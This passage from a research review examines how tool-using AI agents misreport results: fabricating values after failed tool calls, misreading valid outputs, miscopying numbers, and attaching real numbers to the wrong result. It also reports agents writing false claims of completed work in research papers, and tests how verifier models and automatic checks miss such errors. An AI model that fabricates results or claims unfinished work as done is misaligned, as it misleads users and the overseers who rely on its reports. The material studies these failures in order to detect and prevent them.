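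An instruction to verify the output helped less. Adding it to the original prompt reduced dishonest answers to 6.54%, and using it in place of the instruction to rely on the tool's value reduced them to 4.51%. The paper's explanation is that a model told only to verify still has to answer the question and has no approved alternative when the check fails. The status line provides that alternative. The list of examples may also account for some of the gain, since it names the two kinds of output that caused the most dishonest answers.

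The line also reduced fabrication in other prompts, though less completely. For CrewAI, the fabrication rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the eight domains set aside for the final test. A program can read the line and stop a failed lookup from going further. A missing line is also a warning sign, since almost half of the responses without it were fabrications, while more than 99% of those marked FAILED were honest reports.

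The 0.87% figure may not hold in practice. The tools were simple stand-ins that returned prepared outputs, and the status line was tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. The judge came from the same model family, and one person checked a sample of 30 labels. Every tool output in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The experiment didn't measure how often the status line would make an agent reject good data.

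A prompt also cannot help an agent that has no reason to suspect a failure. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to say when data was unavailable and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% when the tool returned partial data. The status line would probably have the same weakness, because an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table will write OK.

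Checking the answer with code has a similar limit. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recalculates simple totals. Together, the monitor and a second language model that supervised the agent's steps reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data. The $32,000 would pass such a check because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

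Preventing these errors requires fixing the tool. Li and colleagues found a search field whose description gave only one example of an accepted term. On questions that depended on that field, the models chose an unrecognised term in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the accepted terms to the tool's machine-readable description, the models did so in none of 89 attempts. For truncated tables, the tool could return the total number of rows with the data, so that the agent or the harness could detect that some were missing.

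## Outputs returned correctly but misread

The docking agent ranked the compounds wrongly because it interpreted less negative scores as stronger binding. Agents also misread correct outputs because of how tools lay out, label or shorten them.

### How a valid output is misread

Many tools return JSON, a text format of nested records with named fields. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on such outputs. In some, the model took the right field from the wrong record. For example, when asked for the floor area of one type of hotel room, it gave the area of another. Similar field names caused other errors. One hotel service returned "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy" for each room, all with different contents. The other common failures were answers in the wrong format and extraction code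 that crashed.

In a plain-text table, a model has to work out a value's column from its position, and miscounting by one shifts every value after it. Xing, He and colleagues (2025) found in *MMTU* that accuracy could fall when they shuffled a table's rows or columns, although this did not change the table's meaning. Long tables were especially hard when the task required reading down a column.

A bare number doesn't show its unit, so an agent that receives 250 from a tool that measures milliseconds may report 250 seconds. Agents also mistake the first page of a list for the whole list, or an estimate for an exact value. The wording of the output often makes the last two mistakes more likely.

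### Why the mistake spreads

Suppose the docking agent has decided that B binds better than A. It looks up ten molecules similar to B, docks them, and recommends the one with the least negative score. Every call is valid and the agent copies every score accurately. Its conclusions agree with one another because they all rest on the same misreading, so comparing the report with the agent's earlier notes would not reveal the error.

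For this reason, some researchers label the first serious mistake in a failed run instead of the most visible one. *Aegis* (2025), which analyses 142 failed traces, gives the example of an agent that retrieves the wrong data early and so gets all its later steps wrong. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest failure from which the agent never recovers.

Agents recover from some misreadings. *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of annotated agent traces, describes misreadings as easier to recover from than failures of an outside service. An agent is most likely to recover when a later output conflicts with its mistaken belief, for example when a shop rejects an order for a size that the agent thought was in stock. The docking agent would get no such warning, because the docking program returns a score for a weak binder just as it does for a strong one.

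### Tests of reading accuracy

Kate and colleagues wrote 1,298 questions about real outputs from six online services covering hotels, car rentals, flight seats, shoes and company filings. The average output was 24,000 to 74,000 characters long, depending on the service. Each question required looking up one value, finding every record that met a condition, or combining records, for example by counting them.

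They tested 15 models in two ways. The model either read the output and answered directly, or wrote a Python program to extract the answer, which the researchers then ran. In some tests the model also received a schema, a description of the output's fields and data types. These are the scores of two of the models, counting only exact matches with the correct answer:

| Model and method | Look up a value | Find matching records | Combine records | All questions |
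|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 87.2% | 41.6% | 53.4% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, code | 84.8% | 60.9% | 79.3% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, code with schema | 76.7% | 74.6% | 84.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, direct answer | 91.7% | 35.3% | 50.3% | 64.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, code | 82.4% | 57.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, code with schema | 82.4% | 59.6% | 85.5% | 76.3% |

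Using code gave better overall scores for 13 of the 15 models, but answering directly worked better for looking up single values for 10 of them. A program that compares every room's price with a limit won't skip a room, but a model reading 60,000 characters easily might. For a simple lookup, code mostly adds ways to fail, such as treating a price stored as the text "USD 95" as a number. With the schema provided, switching GPT-4o from direct answers to code changed 40% of its answers on questions that required combining data from wrong to right, but changed 14% of its lookup answers from right to wrong.

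The scores measure formatting as well as reading, because an exact match requires the right format. GPT-oss-120b had the best overall score, 83.2% with code and a schema, but scored 0% when it answered the matching questions directly, which suggests a formatting problem more than a complete inability to read.

Much of the difficulty is finding the relevant part of a long output. When the researchers increased the output from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens (word fragments), accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral Large. Keeping only the parts of each output needed for the answer raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points. These gains are an upper limit because the researchers used the known answer to decide what to keep.

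These models are now old. Xing and colleagues tested somewhat later ones on 28,136 table questions. GPT-5 did best, scoring 69.6%, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o. The table's format, such as JSON, also affected newer models less. But the questions include tasks such as writing database queries, so the remaining 30% does not measure how often GPT-5 misread a table.

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 158 multiple-choice questions that required PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. PHREEQC writes a long report, and an agent can also have it write chosen values to a separate file with more digits. In one setup, the harness saved the report as a file and gave the agent only a table of contents. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42–60% of runs and usually answered from the separate file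 of values they had chosen.

In one run the correct pH was 2.751. The agent's file gave 2.75065, but GPT-5.1 cut off digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750. This is close to an error in writing down a number, which the next section covers. In other runs the agent plainly misread its output. Its file held a different quantity, such as a logarithm, and the agent gave that as its answer.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued from the same point in both setups. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report in its context and 61.8% with the table of contents. When cutting off digits led to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option in 26 of 35 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

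### Outputs that mislead a careful reader

A formatter is the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text that the model reads. If it leaves out a fact, the model cannot recover that fact by reading more carefully. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes four such defects in a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents, used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York:

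- **Search coverage.** A tool searched only the first 1,000,000 characters of a document's text, but when it found nothing it returned the words "Searched the FULL text".
- **Totals.** A search by date returned at most 20 documents. For 1920 the output began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched.
- **Estimates.** A tool worked out a page number from how far through the text a match occurred, and a draft of the formatter printed it like a confirmed page number.
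- **Identifiers.** Documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, which the output did not label. All but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent that requested a scan with a document number therefore got a real scan of the wrong thing and a success status.

Jeffries took 40 real tool results, ten for each defect, and wrote two versions of each output. One had the misleading wording and the other included the missing information. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question from each version five times, which makes 1,200 runs. The main results leave out eight cases used to refine the grading:

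| Defect | Answers with an unsupported claim, misleading wording | Answers with an unsupported claim, complete wording |
|---|---|---|
| Search coverage | 100% | 8% |
| Totals | 62% | 0% |
| Estimates | 100% | 20% |
| Identifiers | 100% | 94% |

Adding the missing information reduced unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points for the first three defects. Part of this effect may come from instructions, since some complete versions also included directions for using the information. In one coverage case, the agent was told in the misleading version that it could report the term as absent from the transcript, and in the complete version not to do so. The rates do not measure how often formatters cause errors in ordinary use, because the cases were chosen because they mislead and the agents could not make further calls to investigate.

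Some errors with estimates survived because the tool based one estimate on another. A line of its output labelled "page 8 of 14" as an estimate but also gave 149 as the page number in the wider archive, which the tool had calculated from the same guess. Agents sometimes reported 149 as definite.

The identifier defect barely improved. The user asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number, so the right answer was that no scan number was available. Changing "1064" to "doc:1064" did not stop agents from offering it as a scan number, and only 7 of 120 answers said that the output had none. But this repair was much smaller than the others. The complete version of the totals output included an explicit statement that 4,752 more documents matched, while the example of the identifier output had no sentence saying that the scan number was missing. A short label is therefore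 not enough, but a full sentence might still work.

A second model that checks the agent's work also misses errors caused by misleading outputs. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers for the first three defects and asked three verifier models whether the tool output supported them. The verifiers accepted the answers in all 90 verdicts when the output had the misleading wording and rejected them in all 90 when it had the complete wording. They had read the text correctly both times, because the false answers agreed with the misleading outputs.

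Another test used 46 false answers that agents had actually written. Verifiers that saw only the tool output accepted 96% when asked whether the answer was supported and 98% when asked whether it was correct. When given the missing facts, they still accepted 61% as supported but none as correct, so they needed both those facts and the question about correctness to reject every false answer.

A harness can remove information too. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a computer's activity. Its harness cut long outputs at a fixed number of characters, although the longest prompt filled less than 6% of the available context. The cuts always removed whatever came last, and they turned 3,827 of 11,189 outputs into broken JSON. Among the cut outputs, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and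 another in only 4.7%.

The agent did far worse on faults that appeared only in the list that was usually cut, but Sehgal and colleagues could not establish that the cut was the reason. When they reintroduced the cut in a controlled experiment, the agent still found the culprit in all 15 runs, but it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53 because it had to find the evidence elsewhere. A less conspicuous culprit might have left no other evidence.

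### The agent's error or the tool's

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) separates failures caused by the agent, by outside conditions and by both. One of its examples of a possible mixed case is a malformed output that the agent should have checked. The archive's defects can be divided similarly, by whether a careful reader with only the output and the tool's description could have avoided the error.

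Nobody could have known from "Searched the FULL text" that the search had stopped early. An agent that repeats this has understood the output and reported it faithfully, so the formatter is at fault. The formatter and the agent share the fault for unsupported totals. "Found 20 document(s)" suggests that the archive holds 20, but an agent could limit itself to saying that its search returned 20, which Jeffries's grading rules allowed. Agents avoided the unsupported claim in 38% of answers. The agent is mainly at fault when it gives a number labelled "doc" as a scan number or takes the floor area from the wrong hotel room.

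The developer shares the blame with the agent for the wrong docking ranking unless the tool's description stated whether higher or lower scores are better.

Training a model to read more carefully should help with the hotel-room errors, but it cannot restore a fact that the formatter removed.

### How often agents misread outputs

Published counts of misread outputs differ widely. Barke and colleagues examined 170 failed runs and gave each a single label for its decisive failure. That failure was misread tool output in 20.5% of the retail runs and about a third of the runs in each of three other settings, or roughly 52 of the 170 runs overall. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found misread tool output or other misread evidence in only 14 of 3,211 failed traces (0.4%).

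The two studies counted different things. The agents in the second study were mostly debating answers to test questions, often without tools. Pitre and colleagues also had a separate category, with 715 traces, for evidence that agents failed to retrieve or attached to the wrong entity or question. A value taken from the wrong record could well be counted there. In another 300 traces, agents ignored a result or did not share it. Barke and colleagues used a broader category that covers any incorrect reasoning about a tool's output.

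Both studies selected runs that had failed, so neither figure is a rate for agents in general. The first figure still suggests that misreading is a common cause of failure when agents depend heavily on tools.

### Detection

Code can often check a claim by recomputing it from the raw output. In one run described by Barke and colleagues, a shop's agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. Their system wrote a check that counted the options in the tool's output and found that the agent's number was wrong. Such a check has to use the right field. If the agent and the check both confuse "name" with "room_name", the check will confirm the agent's mistake.

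Another option is to give a second model the raw output and the schema, without the agent's conclusion. Kate and colleagues found that a schema helped all 15 models when they wrote code but only 7 when they answered directly, so the second model should probably write its own extraction code. The models in that study were answering questions, so the benefit of a schema for checking is untested.

A checker can rerun a tool that always gives the same result for the same input. Zhang and colleagues reran 11,007 simulations to find out whether each agent had computed the correct value, whether that value had reached the agent's context, and whether the agent had then given it as the answer. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 agents computed the correct value about as often in both setups, so the losses came from what the agents read and how they used it.

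None of these methods can recover a fact that never reached the trace. To find such a fact, someone has to compare the tool's code with the text it produces. Jeffries wrote a prompt for a coding agent to make this comparison for every formatter in a program. On the archive's system, two coding agents found both defects that were still live and 12 others. Jeffries already knew of the original defects when writing the prompt, so the results on other software are more convincing. In the open-source agent system Hermes, the audit found a file search that cut matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. It also found a misleading message in another system, OpenClaw, whose maintainers accepted the fix.

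### Remedies

The agent should use code to extract answers to questions that involve filtering or counting. When looking up a single value, returning a shorter output may help more, because the model has fewer similar records to confuse.

A truncated list or table should come with the true total and a notice that explains what to do next. *TurnCost* (2026) examines 518 truncated outputs from coding agents. After a notice with advice on narrowing the search, the agent's next action narrowed it 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% after a notice without advice. Only 50 of the notices lacked advice, and the two kinds weren't randomly assigned, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

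Offering a second page is less reliable. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, found no case in one product's logs of an agent asking for the next part of a truncated output. This did not hold in two other sets of logs, but a tool should still put the most relevant items in the first part.

A harness that must shorten an output can cut between records instead of within one. When Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 recorded outputs, cutting at a fixed length broke every output over the limit, and cutting by whole records broke none. Two of the seven agent frameworks they surveyed still cut by position. One, smolagents, removes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters.

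Jeffries recommends using software to enforce the difference between kinds of identifier. If document and scan numbers have different types, the scan tool can reject a document number instead of returning an unrelated scan. This would not stop an agent from giving a user the wrong number, but a harness could run the same check on the final answer. A field's name can likewise include the unit, as in "docking_score_kcal_per_mol".

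If the same result exists in several places, the harness should specify which one the agent should use. Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to answer from PHREEQC's report, not from the agent's own files. Among runs in which GPT-5.2 saw the correct value, the share with a correct answer rose from 83.5% to 98.8%. With an instruction to round correctly, which did not name a file, the share was 81.5%.

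## Numbers changed or attached to the wrong result

The docking agent changed B's score from −7.4 to −4.7, but it could instead have given B A's score of −9.1. Studies that distinguish these two errors have found many more correctly copied numbers attached to the wrong result than miscopied numbers.

### Values that change in copying

An agent that presents a table of results usually writes out every cell again. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, 2026) measured the errors this causes in a travel company's agent. The test used 50 queries and presented the results of each in four ways, for a total of 200 trials. The model received a list of flights, saved earlier from real search services, and a fixed instruction to present it. It didn't have to search for or select anything, so the errors arose in the writing.

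In three of the four conditions, the model wrote the table itself, as formatted text, as JSON, or as JSON with a structure enforced by the model's provider. In all three, 87–89% of the cells were accurate and the rest counted as corrupted. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and none triggered an error message. Enforcing the structure did not improve overall accuracy, since a wrong departure time can still be valid JSON.

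Hoang's scoring gives a table zero if it has the wrong number of rows, even if every row is correct. One missing flight can therefore count as dozens of corrupted cells, so the 11–13% figure doesn't measure how often the model changed values.

A later experiment on the same company's agent lets us tell omissions from changes. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, tested conversations in which a user narrows down a list of flights. In one version of the agent, the model rewrote the table at every turn. In the other, the model only chose the filter settings, and software stored the flights and applied the filters. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rewritten tables were fully correct in 45.7% of 339 turns, compared with 92.3% for the stored ones.

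The size of the table made most of the difference. Hoang gave the model the first few rows of a fixed list, asked for the afternoon departures, and then repeated the request with more rows:

| Rows given to the model | Correct answers, model rewrites the table | Correct answers, program filters stored rows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
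| 100 | 6% | 100% |

Hoang inspected 99 failed turns from the tests of table size. In 96 of them, the model wrote real rows but the wrong set of them. In one conversation, the model wrote out 55 of 74 flights. When the user asked for afternoon departures, it worked from its own 55 and returned 45 flights, although only 11 were correct. Changed flight numbers were much rarer, appearing in 25 of 943 turns. In one case, a flight number ending in BR62 became BR68. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, but the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro still got only 72.0% of the full set of turns right when it rewrote the tables.

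Filtering a list involves reading as well as copying, so some of these failures could equally be misread outputs. The same is true of the errors in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested small models on questions about tables. A second model checked each response for misquoted or omitted table content and found such errors in 5.7% of responses from gpt-oss-20b and 14.0% from Qwen3-8B. Telling Qwen3-8B not to miscite or omit anything lowered its rate only to 12.5%. Almost half of its faulty responses still reached the right answer, so a test that grades only final answers would miss them. Models also tended to repeat a wrong value once they had written it, relying on their own text instead of the table.

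That tendency matters when an agent revises a report many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on editing documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The documents included diagrams and textile patterns, so the 25% doesn't measure how often numbers change. However, a number that an agent retypes in every draft is exposed to the same risk.

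An agent can also do the whole analysis correctly and then misstate the result. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks, defines this as a "final output mistake". A language model assigned each of 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models to one of 39 types of failure, and classified none as final output mistakes. In seven runs, the agent had worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it, which the benchmark counts as a failure of reasoning.

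Although the count was zero in 74 runs, the true share among such runs could be as high as about 4%. Each run also received only one label, so the count would miss a miscopied figure in a run that failed for a bigger reason. Still, if miscopying were a leading cause of failure for these models, it should have shown up at least once.

### Real numbers with the wrong label

An agent can copy a number correctly and still give a wrong answer. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, asked three agents 540 questions about company filings with the US securities regulator. One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is the figure in the filings for one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

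*NumTrace* checks separately whether a number matches its source and whether it describes what the agent says it describes. In 67.5–81.8% of each agent's failing claims, the number matched the source but the agent misstated what it described. The agents were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so newer, larger models also make this error. On questions about groups of firms, about 91% of claims had a number that matched the source, but fewer than half correctly stated what the number described.

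Not all of these are misattributed numbers in the sense used here, because the category includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The agents could also make only six searches per question, which in a trial with standard searches was enough to find all the evidence for just 57% of questions. An agent that never saw the other firms' holdings may have believed that 256 was the total. In that case, it misread the output before it wrote anything.

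The most detailed evidence on misattribution comes from scientific papers written by agents. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories. For each problem, the agent received a published paper, its code and data, and a direction for follow-up work, then had to run experiments and write a new paper. The instructions required every number in the new paper to trace to a log entry.

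Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity check, which a paper fails if it breaks any rule. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The judge, also GPT-6 Astra, found numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 papers. These findings do not show whether the agent invented a number, mistyped it or took it from the wrong run. The judge also found false claims of completed work in 68 papers, which belong with the never-run actions.

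Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, set out to answer that question from the files the agents had left behind. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and labelled each by hand:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
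| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, not a result, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

This leaves 211 reported results, of which 53 were unsupported, and 47 of those (89%) came from the wrong source. The sample deliberately over-represented numbers that an automatic checker had approved, so the raw percentages do not represent the papers as a whole. After weighting to correct for this, the wrong-source share was 81%.

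The errors followed a few patterns, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues give an example of each:

| Pattern | Number in the paper | What the files contain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | 0.045 as the error of the proposed method | 0.0453, a standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong model | 0.9992 as the fidelity of the proposed method | 0.99920, from the baseline method |
| Wrong aggregation | An average over three runs | The value from one run, or a different type of error |
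| Wrong condition | 0.144 as the error of one version of a model | 0.1437, from another version |
| Unrelated line | 1.57 as the factor by which a circuit grew | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not result | 0.1000 as a model's result | A value in a training configuration |

The first four mistakes are easy to make when a project has many runs with similar names, and they can do serious damage. For example, if the baseline produced the fidelity of 0.9992, the paper credits the new method with a result it did not achieve.

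Of the six numbers that were not found, some were quoted from earlier literature, and others seemed to be calculations that the agent made while writing and never saved. The files don't show which of the six, if any, the agent made up.

### Searching the files for a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested an automatic check that searches the agent's output files for each reported number. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of their two samples and 95% in the other. This check cannot detect a number attached to the wrong result, because the number still appears somewhere in the files.

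Large projects also produce so many numbers that almost any value will match one of them. To measure this, the researchers shifted reported numbers by seven units in the last digit, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. About 88% of the altered values still matched an entry in the agent's files.

This also weakens the 81% figure. A number that an agent invented would probably have matched something in the files by chance, and the annotators could have labelled it "wrong source" instead of "not found". The share of unsupported numbers with a match (89%) is close to the share of shifted numbers with a match (88%). The split between the two labels therefore cannot show on its own that the agents copied real results instead of inventing them.

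The kind of value each number matched is better evidence. A fidelity that agrees to four digits with the baseline's fidelity probably came from the baseline, but a circuit measurement that agrees with a timer could easily be a coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that only a few of the 47 were matches with unrelated lines such as timers, so their conclusion that misattribution is common is plausible, though the true share could be lower than 81%.

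### Checking the context as well as the value

Their alternative is a program that also compares the words around a reported number with the words around the matching entry in the files. It involves no language model and always gives the same result for the same files. It works as follows:

1. **Collect the claims.** The program extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It ignores whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit, which match too much. For each number it stores the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.

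2. **Collect the evidence.** It then reads the result files and logs. Each value in them comes with its own context, such as the name of its field and file. The program skips the agent's prose and code, because a number the agent wrote there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

3. **Match the values.** A claim with value v and d decimal places matches an entry with value u if the entry rounds to the claim:

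   |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

   For a percentage, the program also tries 100 × u, so that 8.04% can match 0.0804.

4. **Score the context.** Let C be the set of words around the claim and E the set of words attached to the entry. The score is

   s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

   where |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in both together. The claim's score, S, is the highest score among its matching entries. Matches in bulk data, such as very long lists, do not count.

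5. **Try wrong values.** The program repeats steps 3 and 4 with ten decoys, values that differ from the claim by ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10 units in the last digit. For 0.4583 the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The words around the claim stay the same.

6. **Calculate a p-value.** This measures how easily a wrong value could have scored as well:

   p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / (1 + 10)

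If no decoy does as well as the claim, p is 1/11 (about 0.09), the lowest possible value. If one does, p is 2/11 (about 0.18).

7. **Give a verdict.** The program certifies the claim if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, so a single decoy that ties with the claim is enough to prevent certification. If no entry outside the bulk data matches, the verdict is "untraced". In all other cases it is "unattributed", which means that the value exists but the program could not identify it as the result in question.

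Suppose a claim has nine words around it and an entry has four. If they share three words, there are ten different words in all, and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. If they share only one, there are twelve different words and the score is about 0.10, which is too low to certify.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues illustrate the method with two real claims. In the first, a paper on quantum simulation reports that the "half-chain entropy" rises to 0.8749 bits. The files contain 0.87487 in a field called "half_chain_entropy_bits". The difference is 0.00003, within the permitted 0.00005, so the values match. The context score is 0.38 and no decoy scores as well, so p is 1/11. The program certifies the claim, which the annotators also judged traceable.

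In the second case, a paper gives 0.1000 as the result of a model that works from raw sensor data. Twenty-four entries in the files match, so the number would pass a simple search. The entry with the most similar context is a training setting. Its score is 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12, so the program does not certify the claim. The annotators labelled the claim "wrong source". Because the score was so close to the threshold, slightly different wording could have changed the program's verdict.

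The researchers fixed both thresholds before anyone labelled a number, so they could not have tuned the thresholds to fit the labels. The program certified 85 of the 211 reported results, and the annotators judged 78 of the 85 (92%) traceable. In the sample set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The program's two tests catch different errors. Judged against the human labels, the context score alone was just as precise as both tests together, and it certified more numbers. But it would also have certified 18.9% of the deliberately wrong values, compared with 1.3% when the decoy test was added. The decoy test is therefore most useful against an agent that invents a number close to a plausible entry, an error the annotators could rarely have confirmed in this sample.

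### Uncertified numbers are usually correct

The program left 126 of the 211 results uncertified, and the annotators judged 80 of those traceable. Treating "not certified" as "false" would catch the 46 bad numbers but also wrongly reject those 80.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had missed. In 13 cases, the program found the right entry but its score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and most of its words concerned the others. In six, the decoys matched equally well, which happens in dense grids of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one.

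The researchers also ran the program on 99 of the 135 papers. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. These are not rates of correct numbers. The researchers argue that the gap reflects real differences in traceability, because in the labelled sample the program certified about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents. But they chose that sample to have a similar proportion of certified numbers from each paper, which would tend to hide a difference. Across all papers the program finds only about a third of the traceable numbers, but it must have found a larger share of Sol's, since it certified 63% of all the numbers in Sol's papers. Part of the gap may therefore come from clearer names in the OpenAI agents' files. The figure for Astra is also based on only four papers,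 with 113 numbers in total.

The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as high as Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers, even though 99% of them appeared somewhere in its files. The judge checks only two or three criteria about numbers in each paper, so Opus 5.5 may score well by reporting its headline results correctly while being less careful with the rest. The researchers examined 14 of its uncertified numbers and found some that were traceable and others that it had apparently calculated while writing and never saved.

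### A language model as the verifier

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to verify the numbers. It received what the human annotators had seen first: the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries from the files. The table compares it with the other two methods on all 211 results:

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
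|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 (100%) | 50 (94%) |
| Value and context program | 78 (49%) | 7 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 (95%) | 19 (36%) |

Of the unsupported numbers, Opus accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source (40%) and none of the six that were not in the files. A misattributed number matches a real entry that looks similar to the claim, and the only difference may be one word in a field name, such as "std" for a standard deviation.

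The two methods work better together. Of the 129 results that the researchers had not used to tune any method, the program and Opus both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Opus can also sort the numbers that the program leaves uncertified. When Opus called one of these traceable, it was right 80% of the time, so a person could check the others first. The comparison doesn't show how well Opus would do alone, because the program had already found the three entries for it.

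These results come from one benchmark of computational research, and both annotators were members of the research team. When they labelled the same 48 numbers separately, they agreed on 94%, although this figure includes four labels that the first annotator changed after checking them against the written rules. The first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and gave the same label to only 75%. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the original labels may include too few misattributions.

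The benchmark's verdicts depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same rules but different surrounding software. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed six. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents highest, so the ranking of the companies looks more reliable than the figure of 21 papers out of 135.

### Inserting numbers instead of retyping them

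The most direct remedy is to stop the model from typing results. In the docking example, the harness would save each score in a file under the compound's name. The agent would then write a placeholder such as "docking score of compound B", and a program would replace it with −7.4, so the agent could no longer swap the digits.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that generating reports from result files in this way would remove most of the misattribution they found, but they did not test this. Inserting stored values is not enough by itself, since agents in the benchmark already inserted many numbers through macros, short commands that stand for a stored value. If the agent writes the placeholder for compound A in a sentence about compound B, the program will insert A's value, −9.1. A macro for the new method's fidelity can also hold the baseline's value.

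To prevent this, the program has to insert the label and the value from the same record, for example as a complete table row with the compound, score and unit. Where the agent writes the sentence itself, each number needs a source reference that a program can check. The stored record must also identify the experiment, metric and run, because a field called "mean" does not show which mean it holds.

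Some systems now include such checks. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research agent that tags every claim in its first draft with a source, such as a log line or a score file. A program then confirms that each source exists and that the main score is correct. A second check compares the finished text with the same sources, since rewording can introduce new errors. When the researchers reran the submitted code, the score was correct in all 12 of the agent's papers they could check, compared with 42% for one competing system. The test covers only one main score per paper, so it does not show whether the other numbers are right.

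*Vibe-Trading* (2026), a system for financial agents, checks each number in an answer against the tool call, field or run that the agent cites for it. If the agent calculated the number, the system also checks the calculation and its inputs. Files that the agent wrote or edited do not count as evidence, even if they match the original output. Without this rule, an agent could save a wrong number to a file and cite the file. The check does not guarantee that the units are right or that the agent has interpreted the number correctly.

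In laboratory work, the link between a number and its source can start when an instrument's data enters the records. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook for people and agents that keeps each stored number linked to its raw file. In one trial, agents stored 46 values. An independent calculation from the raw files closely matched 44 of them and came within a factor of ten of the other two, which depended on how the software had divided up an image or signal.

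A tool can send large tables directly to the user, so that the model doesn't have to copy them. The fourth condition in Hoang's first study did this with flights, which appeared on the user's screen next to the model's text. Every field was correct because the model never rewrote them, and the answer arrived 3.8 times faster than a table written by the model. In the later conversations, this design still failed in 26 of 339 turns. In 22 of those, the model had chosen the wrong filter settings, so the user saw accurate details of the wrong flights.

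## Explanations and conclusions the results do not support

The docking agent attributed A's binding to a hydrogen bond, although its docking program returned only scores. That claim would still be unsupported if every number in the report were corrected.

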